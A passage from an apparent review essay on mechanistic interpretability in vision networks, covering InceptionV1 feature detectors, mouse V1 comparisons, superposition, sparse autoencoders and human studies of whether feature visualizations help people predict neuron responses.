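The varied images were less similar to the most exciting image, pixel by pixel, than the altered images and the photographs were, so similarity alone doesn't explain why the varied images drew strong responses. Each neuron's images also stayed much the same when the researchers changed the starting image, the measure of difference, the synthesis method or the predictive model's architecture. This is a more thorough test of stability across runs than the InceptionV1 detectors received.

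The pattern would have been hard to find using photographs alone. Ding and colleagues ran the model on more than 41 million image crops, and only 0.006% reached 85% of the maximum response. 37% of neurons had more than 20 such crops. These crops resembled the synthetic images but were less varied.

The two parts usually differed in spatial frequency, which links these neurons to high-low frequency detectors. The part with the movable texture had the higher frequency in about 77% of neurons and the lower in about 5%. Ding and colleagues then took the outlines of birds from a set of labelled photographs, filled the bird and the background with striped patterns, and used the model to predict which image would excite each neuron most. For 99.1% of neurons, that image contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both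 for 38.3%. Ding and colleagues note the similarity to the network units and suggest that both kinds of visual system may use such a contrast to detect boundaries.

The mouse neurons resemble the network's detectors but differ from them considerably. The fine and coarse components in InceptionV1 respond to a range of frequencies and are mostly insensitive to the rest of the pattern. The mouse neurons are much more selective. Replacing the fixed part of the pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced their response to 55%, and replacing it with another neuron's texture reduced it to 74%. "Fine on one side, coarse on the other" therefore describes the network units fairly completely but the mouse neurons only partially. In InceptionV1, only fifteen of the 256 channels in mixed3a are such detectors, whereas in the mouse the bias is a tendency across most of the sampled population.

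The boundary result also comes from the predictive model alone. That model is a convolutional network trained on responses to ImageNet photographs, so some of the resemblance to other convolutional networks could come from the model instead of the mouse. The recordings on the second day make this unlikely for the two-part structure, since living neurons responded to the images built from it. They do less to rule it out for the exact percentages for striped birds.

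Whether this fulfils the 2020 hope depends on what counts as a prediction. Schubert and colleagues described the network units five years before the mouse paper, but Ding and colleagues were looking for any variation that a neuron tolerates and noted the resemblance afterwards. Because they weren't searching for high-low frequency detectors, they had less reason to see them where there were none. The case is weaker, though, because nobody had made a specific claim that the mouse data could have refuted, and a loose resemblance is easier to find than an exact match. The result seems to be good evidence that frequency contrast is a useful cue for visual systems in general, and moderate evidence that networks and brains arrive at the same feature.

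Comparing the wiring could provide a sharper test. In InceptionV1, the detectors combine separate fine and coarse inputs, neither of which has much preference for orientation. Ding and colleagues used a reconstruction of the connections between neurons in mouse cortex to examine 706 connected pairs that began from 19 neurons. The receiving neurons tended to tolerate more variation in their images than the neurons that fed them. This is evidence of a hierarchy within V1, but it doesn't identify the separate fine and coarse inputs to a two-part neuron that one would expect from the network's circuit.

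## Dog heads, cars and neurons with several meanings

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors are in InceptionV1's early layers, where a short program can draw almost anything a unit responds to. The later layers contain units for heads, legs, wheels and whole animals, which are much harder to draw, so researchers rely more on optimized images, photographs and weights. Many of these units also respond to more than one thing, which raises the question of whether single neurons are the right thing to study.

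### Two pathways for one kind of head

InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit for dog heads across four layers. For three layers, the circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. Then a unit takes positive input from both and responds to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

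A small example shows what the inhibition does. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place, and give all the connections a strength of 1:

L = ReLU(l − r), R = ReLU(r − l), U = L + R = |l − r|

A clear left-facing head (l = 10, r = 0) gives U = 10, and so does a clear right-facing one. A jumble of parts from both (l = r = 10) gives U = 0. If the network simply added up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appeared, the jumble would score 20, twice as much as a real head. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced the more sophisticated design.

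The real circuit is less strict than the example. Information about parts of heads also reaches the later units by more direct routes, and the optimized image for the final unit shows a head with impossible geometry. Olah and colleagues still found the image informative about what the unit detects, and the photographs that activate the unit were consistent with it.

The positions of the weights also fit the explanation. Some units detect a head together with a neck, and their weights make them respond to the head only on the correct side. Where the pathways join, the positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, so that the snouts can meet at one point. The mirrored weights are good evidence because a mistake in naming the units would be unlikely to produce them. However, the names depend more on optimized images and photographs than they did for curves,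 because the grid of weights traced the shape of the curves.

Olah and colleagues left the most direct test, editing the weights, for later work. If their account is right, removing the negative weights between the pathways should make the final unit respond more to jumbled heads, while changing its response to ordinary heads much less.

### What the pictures of 4e:55 can settle

The dog-head unit and 4e:55 both respond to several arrangements of pixels. Olah and colleagues call any such unit "multifaceted", and reserve "polysemantic" for units like 4e:55 that respond to unrelated things.

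Unit 4e:55 may detect a layout that cat faces and car fronts share, since a car has two headlights above a grille much as a cat has two eyes above a mouth. Olah and colleagues reject this explanation because the optimized images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. These details are some evidence against it, because whiskers would not increase the activation of a unit that responded only to layout, so the search would not favor them. But *Feature Visualization* obtained the range of pictures for this unit with the diversity term, which can add unrelated details. A cleaner test would be to measure the unit's response to a drawing of the bare layout, without whiskers or chrome.

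The pictures can also be interpreted in different ways. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* described this neuron's images as cats, foxes and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Both lists include cats and cars, which is enough to call the neuron polysemantic, but they differ on whether the remaining item is foxes or cat legs.

Images can show that a unit responds to several things, but even a perfect set wouldn't show whether those things belong together. Suppose the dog-head unit computes ReLU(left head + right head) and 4e:55 computes ReLU(cat face + car front). The formulas have the same form, so gradient ascent treats them the same way, and a diversity term will produce images of both inputs for each unit.

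How later layers use these neurons provides a criterion that depends less on a person's judgement. A network that only has to detect dog heads can use the same positive weight for both poses. A network that has to distinguish cats from cars must combine 4e:55 with other neurons that respond to only one of them. There is reason to call two cases one feature if later units use them in the same way, and two features if later units separate them. This test requires the weights or experiments on later layers, so an optimized image of 4e:55 is not enough.

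Polysemantic neurons also make weights harder to interpret. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings. The curve circuit was interpretable largely because each unit in it had one main meaning.

### A car feature spread over dog detectors

Layer mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars, with positive weights from window detectors at the top of its field of view and from wheel detectors at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found that its strong connections to the next layer lead to a number of neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than to a better car detector.

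They call this superposition, and think that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Suppose that three neurons A, B and C each respond with 3 to a different dog feature, and that a car adds 2 to all three. Later units could then compute:

- car = ReLU(A + B + C − 3)
- first dog feature = ReLU(A − (B + C)/2)

A car produces the activations (2, 2, 2), so the car formula gives 3 and the dog formula gives 0. The first dog feature produces (3, 0, 0), so the car formula gives 0 and the dog formula gives 3. The other two dog features can be detected the same way, so three neurons carry four features. The scheme fails when several features occur together. Two dog features at once produce (3, 3, 0), and the car formula gives 3 although there is no car.

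A layer with n neurons has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a large layer can store many more features than it has neurons. These features interfere only a little, as long as few of them are active at once. Dogs and cars are a good pair to combine because they seldom appear in the same photograph.

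Olah and colleagues suggest that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because mixed4c contains a clean car detector and the network mixes cars with dogs only afterwards. If the two had been mixed from the start, the network might simply have failed to separate them.

The order shows that the network could separate cars from dogs, but not that mixing them is useful. Training might have left some car signal in the dog neurons because it did no harm. Ruling this out would require showing that later layers recover the car signal from the mixture and rely on it. This is also only one example. Still, superposition explains why a network that can build a clean detector would have neurons like 4e:55, and why their meanings seem so arbitrary.

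Activation maximization can also miss a second cause of a neuron's activity when another cause activates the neuron more strongly. In the example, neuron A responds with 3 to a dog and 2 to a car, so the search may never show a car. Olah and colleagues found the car feature by following weights forward from a neuron they understood. Pictures of the dog neurons alone might not have revealed it.

### Neurons against random directions

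If networks spread features over several neurons, there is no obvious reason to prefer a single neuron to any other direction in the layer. *Feature Visualization* reports that Szegedy and colleagues found no advantage for neurons in 2013, but that Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found one. The paper partly agrees with both, but its examples of random directions were hand-picked for being interpretable, so they can't show how often random directions are interpretable.

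It makes sense that neurons have some advantage over other directions, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and sets its negative values to zero. When an important feature has its own neuron, the ReLU can remove weak interference from it more directly than if the feature's direction lay between the neurons' axes.

Random directions may seem interpretable partly because of how people judge them. Suppose that a direction mixes a dog feature with weight 0.6 and a car feature with weight 0.5, and that both features are usually zero and occasionally reach 100. The photographs that activate the direction most will mostly show dogs, since a strong dog scores 60 and a strong car 50. Someone who looks only at those photographs, or at an optimized image, will see a dog detector, while the whole range of activations would reveal a mixture. Maximum-activation images are therefore a lenient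 test for both random directions and polysemantic neurons.

Both findings are compatible with superposition. Some features may lie close to a single neuron, while many others may lie along directions that are unlikely to be found by checking individual neurons or sampling random directions. Researchers later used sparse autoencoders to search for these directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

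Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small language model, and the method works in the same way on images. It takes a layer's activation vector x, turns it into a longer list of feature activations f, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the layer. Training adjusts the weights Wₑ, the offsets bₑ and b, and the directions to minimize

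L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalizes activity so that only a few features are active for any one input. The directions need a fixed length, or the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long. Gorton dealt with this by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction.

The experimenter chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature of strength s occurs alone and its direction has length 1, the loss for an activation f is (s − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore shrinks every activation a little and deletes the weakest ones. Curve detectors' weak responses were the hardest to interpret, so a strong penalty may make a feature look cleaner simply by removing such responses.

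The penalty also affects which directions the autoencoder learns. Suppose that a layer has three neurons. A curve at one orientation produces (1, 1, 0), and a curve at a very different orientation produces (1, 0, 1). The first neuron responds to both, like the double-curve unit 3b:359. An autoencoder could rebuild both vectors perfectly in two ways:

| Features learned | Active features per curve | Penalty per curve |
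|---|---|---|
| One for each neuron | 2, each with activation 1 | 2λ |
| One for each orientation | 1, with activation √2 | 1.41λ |

Both solutions give the same reconstruction, but the penalty favours one feature per orientation. Only the first solution keeps a double-curve feature.

### What happened to the neurons of the early layers

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers of InceptionV1. For mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as inputs. It was trained on five billion activations, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Gorton sampled strong activations more often because most positions show little more than background. Gorton then looked at an optimized image for each feature, and at photographs from ten equal ranges of activation, to avoid judging features by their strongest examples alone.

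Gorton tested the curve detectors most carefully, drawing curves at many orientations and radii, as in the original experiments, and recording how the new features responded. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations in the gaps between those neurons. The original researchers could not have found these extra curve detectors by examining neurons one at a time, because the network spreads each detector over several neurons.

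This result supports and corrects the 2020 work. A method with no built-in information about curves and no list of neurons to reproduce found the same detectors again, so they are not just a product of the researchers' decision to look at single neurons. But the list of ten neurons was incomplete, and the optimized images of those ten could not have shown that others were missing.

The double-curve unit 3b:359 split much as the small example would suggest. Gorton suspected that the leftover double-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with higher penalties. The leftover feature shrank, and the two single-curve features grew correspondingly stronger. This trend suggests that the two single curves are the better description, but doesn't prove it, because the penalty favors this kind of solution.

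The autoencoder split other neurons less cleanly. Unit 3b:376 responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and the autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur. These features overlap, since every boundary with fur is also a boundary. Whether the layer has one boundary feature that fur strengthens, or two features, seems to depend partly on how we choose to count them. The autoencoder split unit 44 of conv2d1, which the original researchers couldn't classify, into detectors for brightness gradients at several orientations, for colour contrast and for more complicated edge patterns. This split made the neuron much easier to describe.

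Gorton presents these cases as seemingly representative but doesn't defend that impression systematically. The cases show that sparse autoencoders can find features that are clearer than individual neurons, but not how often this happens.

### Features that cross the branches

The filters of each size in a mixed layer form a separate branch. To save computation, Gorton trained the mixed3b autoencoder only on the 5 × 5 branch, assuming that each feature would occupy the branch that suited it best. A later autoencoder trained on the whole layer showed that this was often wrong. No feature lay entirely in the 5 × 5 branch, and many seemed to be spread over several branches. The feature most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had about 80% of its positive weight there, while some had almost none.

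Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in a single branch, so the choice of branch had little effect on the main result. The choice matters more for features that extend across branches, because an autoencoder trained on one branch receives only part of each and may miss some altogether. How much of the layer a researcher includes therefore affects the list of features, as do λ and the number of features.

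Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the work to mixed4a through mixed4e, using whole layers. These autoencoders have no λ. They keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero:

f = TopK(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ), with k = 32

Mixed4c has 512 channels and 16 times as many features, and 32 of these 8,192 features can be active at once. This limit makes sparsity easy to control, but a simple patch of sky and a crowded street get the same number of features.

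Bozoukov gives examples of branches that specialize. In the 5 × 5 branches, features in mixed4a tend to concern complex shapes, and those in mixed4b tend to concern animals in a particular pose or position. By mixed4d and mixed4e, many are specific to certain animals. Colour features in mixed4d draw heavily on a branch with 1 × 1 filters, which makes sense because a filter that small can't detect a shape by itself.

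The strength of the specialization is harder to judge. Bozoukov counts one feature in mixed4c as specialized because about 40% of its norm comes from the 5 × 5 branch, which supplies 64 of the layer's 512 channels. If the norm is the usual Euclidean length, a direction spread evenly over all channels would already have √(64/512), or about 35%, of its norm in that branch, so 40% would be unremarkable. If the figure is a share of the summed weights, an even spread would give 12.5%, and 40% would be a clear preference. The 80% that Gorton found for the most concentrated feature in mixed3b is high by either measure.

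One of Bozoukov's circuits resembles the dog-head circuit. In mixed4b, one feature responds to animals facing left and another to animals facing right. Both connect to a single feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which connects to features in mixed4d for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs. If this is correct, the network combines left and right here too, and the pattern appears in learned directions as well as in neurons.

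The support is modest. To trace a connection, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most closely related to a feature, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and then chose the feature most similar to it. This method finds one strong link at each step but gives little information about the alternatives. The paper also describes the mixed4c feature both as a detector of animal faces and as a detector of animals near the bottom of the image. The circuit also lacks the mutual inhibition that made the 2020 example distinctive. Bozoukov found the optimized images in these layers abstract and often hard to read, and used photographs to make sense of them.

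### How many curve features are there?

The number of curve detectors in mixed3b depends on the method, since there are ten neurons and a sparse autoencoder adds more. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) uses a method that treats rotated features as related from the start. A group crosscoder receives the activations for one image and predicts the activations for 32 versions of it, made from 16 rotations and their mirror images. Each learned feature therefore has 32 blocks of weights, one for each version. To compare two features, Gorton shifted the blocks of one through every rotation and reflection and kept the best match.

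On a map of these similarities, the features formed clusters that largely correspond to the families people had described by hand. The blocks also showed each feature's symmetry. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn and a line feature after half a turn, as expected from their shapes.

The clusters were more distinct than those of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but part of the improvement may come from how similarity was measured. Gorton compared the ordinary features without trying rotations, so two curve detectors at different angles could look dissimilar. The symmetries are stronger evidence, because the crosscoder learned that a line is unchanged by half a turn when it could have learned otherwise.

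There may be no natural number of curve features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. Each feature covered an arc, and as the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the arcs shrank and the loss kept falling slightly. Someone who examined the features one by one would count 4, 8 or 24 detectors for the same data, depending on the size of the autoencoder.

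The same mechanism could hide other features. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving n directions to a continuous feature reduces its loss in proportion to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, an autoencoder with N directions finds only about

D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

distinct features, which is a shrinking share of N. In one simulation, 100 million directions yielded only 3 million features, because a single common continuous feature absorbed most of the rest. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real networks behave this way. When they let the distance of the points from the centre vary as well, the loss soon stopped falling, and the autoencoders no longer divided the shape ever more finely. Real features also vary in strength, so this second case may be the more realistic one.

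The single block that Fel and colleagues found for curves of every orientation avoids the count altogether. To check its waves, they compared the block with the layer's own response to the drawn curves and with the effect of noise:

| Share of variance that repeats after | Full turn | Half turn | Third of a turn | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer's own response | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
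| Block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Simple circle plus noise, passed through the block | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The last row shows that noise can't account for the second and third waves. The first two rows show that the block gives more weight to the simplest wave than the layer does, so this decomposition also changes what it describes. The circle of orientations is in the network, but its exact shape depends on the method.

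*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* provides some general evidence for blocks. On artificial data made by adding up curved shapes and single directions, blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each component's variance, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. That test favours blocks, since Fel and colleagues built half of the components in the form that blocks assume. Their results for DINOv3 are more informative. Blocks described its activations more compactly than single directions did, and the average block used only about three of its 16 available dimensions. Fel and colleagues still expect that blocks won't suit every kind of network.

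These results weaken the part of the 2020 claim that equates features with directions, since a curve's orientation seems to need several dimensions. The rest of the claim holds up better for curves, because neurons, sparse features, rotated families and blocks all give the same prediction of what happens when a curve turns, and tests with drawn curves or rotated photographs confirm it each time. For cars and most of the later layers, the evidence across decompositions is much weaker, consisting of a few examples rather than systematic tests.

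Optimized images do little to help choose among the decompositions, because activation maximization will produce an image for any direction. Fel and colleagues made images for a series of points inside one DINOv3 block, and the images changed smoothly from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets. A viewer who saw only the first and last images would probably have counted two features, but might have counted one after seeing the whole series.

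## Whether people can predict a neuron's response from its optimized image

If the optimized image for channel 4a:143 shows that the channel detects fur, a person who has seen the image should be able to predict which new photographs will activate the channel. Researchers published such images for about a decade before anyone tested this for units in the middle of a network. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) report what they believe was the first such test. They included ordinary photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that the photographs helped people more than the optimized images did.

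### One trial of the first task

Suppose that the channel under test is the fur detector. A trial then works like this:

1. A program runs ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs through InceptionV1, averages the channel's activation over all positions, and ranks the photographs.
2. The 2017 recipe produces nine images that maximize this average and nine that minimize it, with the diversity term switched on.
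3. The participant sees the two sets of nine at the sides of the screen and two photographs in the middle. One photograph comes from near the top of the ranking and the other from the very bottom.
4. The participant clicks on the photograph that seems to belong with the maximizing images, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The screen then shows the correct answer.

Say the two photographs show a spaniel and an airliner, and the spaniel is correct because it activates the channel more. People will choose the spaniel whether they think the optimized images show fur or a dog's head. The task measures whether people can choose the right photograph, which they can often do with a wrong description of the channel. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

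In the comparison condition, everything stays the same except that the eighteen reference images are photographs from the two ends of the ranking.

### Photographs beat optimized images

The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, ten experts and thirteen laypeople, and covered 80 channels. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, later repeated the task online with 260 people and nine of the original channels. The margins in the table are two standard errors:

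| Version of the task | Optimized images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Second experiment, same display | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| Second experiment, one maximizing image only | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Online repeat | 65 ± 3% | 84 ± 3% |

Participants who saw no reference images in the first experiment scored close to chance, so the optimized images clearly helped people predict neurons' responses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, the optimized images raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points in that experiment, and the photographs raised it by roughly 40.

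Accuracy can make understanding look better than it is, because half of all guesses are right. If people understand a share k of the trials and guess on the rest, their accuracy will be

k + (1 − k)/2,

so 82% corresponds to k = 64%, and 65% corresponds to k = 30%. Real participants also have hunches, so this is only a rough conversion.

The 82% is also the best of the three results with the full display. The margins in the first two experiments reflect differences between participants but don't account for the choice of channels. That choice may be why the result for optimized images varied so much between experiments.

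Participants were also more confident with photographs than with optimized images, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Expertise made no significant difference. Results also didn't differ significantly between random channels and those hand-picked for their easy-to-interpret images, which is some reassurance that published examples aren't wildly unrepresentative. But the experiment included only nine hand-picked channels, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

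The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. If a channel responds to feathers, for example, the nine photographs that activate it most might all show birds among leaves, and so might the test photograph. A participant could then match the leaves, the sky or the general look of the scene without working out what the channel detects. The optimized images contain no such scenes, so the participant has to recognize feathers in an unfamiliar style.

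Borowski and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that natural images are the right test because an explanation should describe how units behave on natural images. That is a good reply if the goal is to predict what a network will do with ordinary photographs, but it is less convincing as a defense of the test for finding out what a unit detects, since people could answer correctly just by matching backgrounds.

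### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people about 767 units, and 76,000 of them passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit.

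The 2017 settings suited InceptionV1 but did not transfer well to the other networks, so Zimmermann and colleagues automated the choice of settings. Their program ran for at least 2,500 steps and used the size of the gradient to determine when to stop. It then searched for the largest diversity weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. The researchers left out optimized images for the two vision transformers because they found no method they could justify.

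With photographs, accuracy was about 80% for every network. Optimized images helped less than photographs in every network tested with both. Units were no easier to understand in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. They were slightly harder to understand in the newest architectures than in InceptionV1, although most of the differences between networks were not significant.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Dravid and colleagues' finding that the neurons large networks share become more selective with scale. Those neurons make up a smaller fraction of the total as networks grow, and Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units at random.

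The earlier tests used photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's range. In the easy version, the strongly activating photographs came from the top 200 of roughly a million. For ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 trained on images with captions, Zimmermann and colleagues also drew test photographs from the 99th percentile, around 10,000th place in the ranking. Accuracy with optimized images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with example photographs also fell sharply, and fell further at the 95th percentile.

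This result is the strongest evidence against the idea that an optimized image describes a unit across its range. Oikarinen and Weng found that the top 2% of images accounted for only about a tenth of a neuron's effect on the network. If people can't use an optimized image to predict responses even within that top 2%, they can learn very little from it about most of what the unit does.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the harder task was fair, since nobody could be expected to match the less extreme photographs to the reference images if the two activated a unit for different reasons. They plotted the activations of 15 InceptionV1 units, found a single smooth peak for each, and concluded that each unit should behave similarly across its activation range. This doesn't follow, because a neuron like the one that responds to snow at high activation and dog-like animals at lower activation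 can also have a single smooth peak if the two ranges overlap. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from units that respond to different things at different activation levels, and no set of extreme images could prevent that part of the fall.

Part of the drop in accuracy may also come from the method used to optimize the images. Both networks in the harder test were ResNets, and CLIP recognized few of the images that Görgün and colleagues made for a ResNet-50 with the 2017 method. Results for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples fit this explanation, since optimized images of its units were significantly more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, though photographs remained far better. Nobody has published the harder test for InceptionV1 alongside these results, so it isn't clear how far the near-chance figure applies to the network behind the original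 argument.

The labelled photographs for 3b:379 suggest that people could predict the responses of some InceptionV1 units much better. The researcher who labelled the photographs, using the optimized curve as a standard, in effect did a harder version of this task and did well at high activations. But that was one expert working on one of the best-understood units in the network.

Higher confidence ratings usually went with higher accuracy when people saw photographs, but with optimized images this held for at most two networks. Viewers' feeling that they understand an optimized image is therefore a poor guide to whether they do, which supports the complaint that researchers had relied on that feeling when they refined the method.

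### Judges that need no people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand units this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Several groups have tried to replace the participants with a program.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) scores units with a program that uses measures of image similarity. In each trial, the program picks the test image more similar to the reference images, and a unit's score is the share of trials the program gets right. The program can score any direction in a layer, whereas the human data cover only single units. It uses photographs as references because people had done worse with optimized images when choosing between two different photographs.

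Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) developed an automatic score that correlates well with the human results (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*). Another version of the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports a new experiment with people that confirmed the score's predictions. That version's interactive supplement shows that the score also reproduces the 2023 ranking of networks.

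*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) represents each unit's example images as points in a space where images with similar meanings lie close together. It then computes separate scores for how clear the images' common theme is and whether they have several themes. User studies compare these scores with people's judgements.

These programs make large surveys practical. But if a program can imitate people by comparing how similar images look, a participant can also succeed at the task that way, without knowing what causes the unit to fire.

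A low score is also ambiguous, because it depends on the unit and the viewer as well as the picture. Suppose a unit responds to a fine pattern that people barely notice. An accurate picture of that pattern would help nobody predict the unit's response, while a regularized picture of the objects that usually contain it might help a great deal. Similarly, a picture of a cat's face correctly shows part of what 4e:55 responds to, but a participant who has seen only that picture will have to guess when choosing between a car and a teapot. These experiments measure how useful a picture is to a person, which can differ from how accurate it is.

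### Telling a cause from its company

The best argument for optimized images is still that they can separate what causes a unit to respond from what happens to appear alongside it. The strongest photographs for a feather detector would mostly show birds, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, so a viewer couldn't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or blue sky. Optimization would not favor adding a beak, because a beak would not increase the unit's activation.

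Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether people gain this kind of knowledge. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a response can predict what happens when the cause is removed. Each trial starts with a photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 unit. The participant sees two copies, each with a different square covered. Each square is 90 pixels wide and hides about 16% of the picture. One is placed where covering the image lowers the activation most, and the other where it leaves the activation highest. The participant has to choose the copy that activates the unit more.

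In the example trial shown to participants, the unit's optimized images look like birds, and the photograph shows a bird and a dog by the water. One copy of the photograph hides the bird and the other hides the dog. The correct answer is the copy that hides the dog, which leaves the bird visible. Because both copies come from the same photograph, participants can no longer find the answer by matching the general scene to the optimized images.

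The experiment covered 18 units, with 50 participants in each of five conditions. Chance was again 50%:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine optimized images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimized images | 66% to 67% |

People did better than chance without any reference images because the important part of a photograph is often easy to guess. A simple rule of always keeping the main object visible would have scored 63%. People who saw optimized images scored seven points higher than people who saw no reference images, but no higher than people who saw photographs. Showing five photographs with four optimized images didn't raise accuracy further, although *Feature Visualization* had recommended looking at both. The two lead researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants,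 so carelessness among those participants can't explain the result.

Photographs lost the lead they had in the first task. This fits the suspicion that some of that lead came from resemblance between the reference and test images, though the tasks differ in other ways and the narrow range of scores leaves little room for any method to stand out. The result is still disappointing for the optimized images, which should have done best on this task.

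One reason may be that nine photographs already let viewers separate many causes from their surroundings. If the photographs show birds on branches, on water and in the air, the viewer can rule out the branch as the cause. The optimized image should help most with things that almost always appear together, such as feathers and beaks, or a dog's eyes and the rest of its face. But a square that covers 16% of the picture will often hide a whole face. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed size and shape of the squares limits how precisely they can cover the cause.

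Better images might also help people predict a neuron's response. In the study by Fel and colleagues, MACO images beat the 2017 images on a version of this covering task, with output units of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. The study had no condition with photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO images work as well as photographs or better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which also reports the study, cautions that testing neuron by neuron may be a mistake. If a network spreads its features over many neurons, people may fail to predict a neuron's response because single neurons are the wrong thing to explain.

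Optimization can also start from a photograph instead of noise, which combines the two kinds of explanation. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) takes a photograph x₀ and searches for the image x that maximizes

a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

where a is the activation of the unit or class and h is the list of activations in an early layer. The second term keeps the image close to the original as the network processes it. The parts of the photograph that already activate the unit become exaggerated, so a viewer can see what the unit responds to in that particular scene.

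The method can still mislead viewers. A photograph of an iguana strongly suppressed the class "school bus", yet the iguana changed dramatically when the researchers applied the method to that photograph and class. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the photograph. The researchers therefore hide the changes except where a separate calculation shows that the original photograph contributed to the response.

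A sharper test of the optimized image's supposed advantage would use test images that separate features that usually appear together. For the feather detector, participants could choose between a feather boa and a plucked chicken. Someone who had learned "bird" from the photographs might well pick the chicken, while someone who had learned "feathers" would pick the boa. The spoon with a fur-like texture would be a similar test for 4a:143, and participants could have inferred the right answer from the optimized images without eyes. But the spoon photograph came from a dataset search, so someone who looked through enough photographs could have learned the same thing.

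## Whether the network treats optimized images like natural ones

How much a person learns from an optimized image is a separate question from whether the image accurately shows what the network does. An optimized cat and a photograph of a cat may both strongly activate the "cat" unit while activating quite different units in earlier layers. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in InceptionV1. They reason that people use feature visualization to explain how a network processes natural images, so a good optimized image should activate much the same units as natural images do. They also show that someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations stop matching its behaviour on natural images, but their main results concern unaltered networks.

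A small example shows how the difference could arise in an ordinary network. Suppose the cat unit computes

a = p + 3q,

where p is the response of a paw detector and q is the response of a unit for some fine pattern that photographs hardly ever contain. A photograph of a cat gives p = 10 and q = 0, so a = 10. The search gains three times as much from each unit of q, and may end at p = 0 and q = 20, where a = 60. The fine pattern really does cause the unit to fire, as the argument in *Zoom In* requires. But it plays no part in the unit's response to actual cats.

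### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues tested units in the final layer because each corresponds to one ImageNet category, so it is known what the unit should respond to. They picked ten categories at random and made ten optimized images for each with Lucent, a software library that reimplements the 2017 method. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, excluding those that InceptionV1 misclassified. They then recorded the network's activations at its 138 layers and sub-layers.

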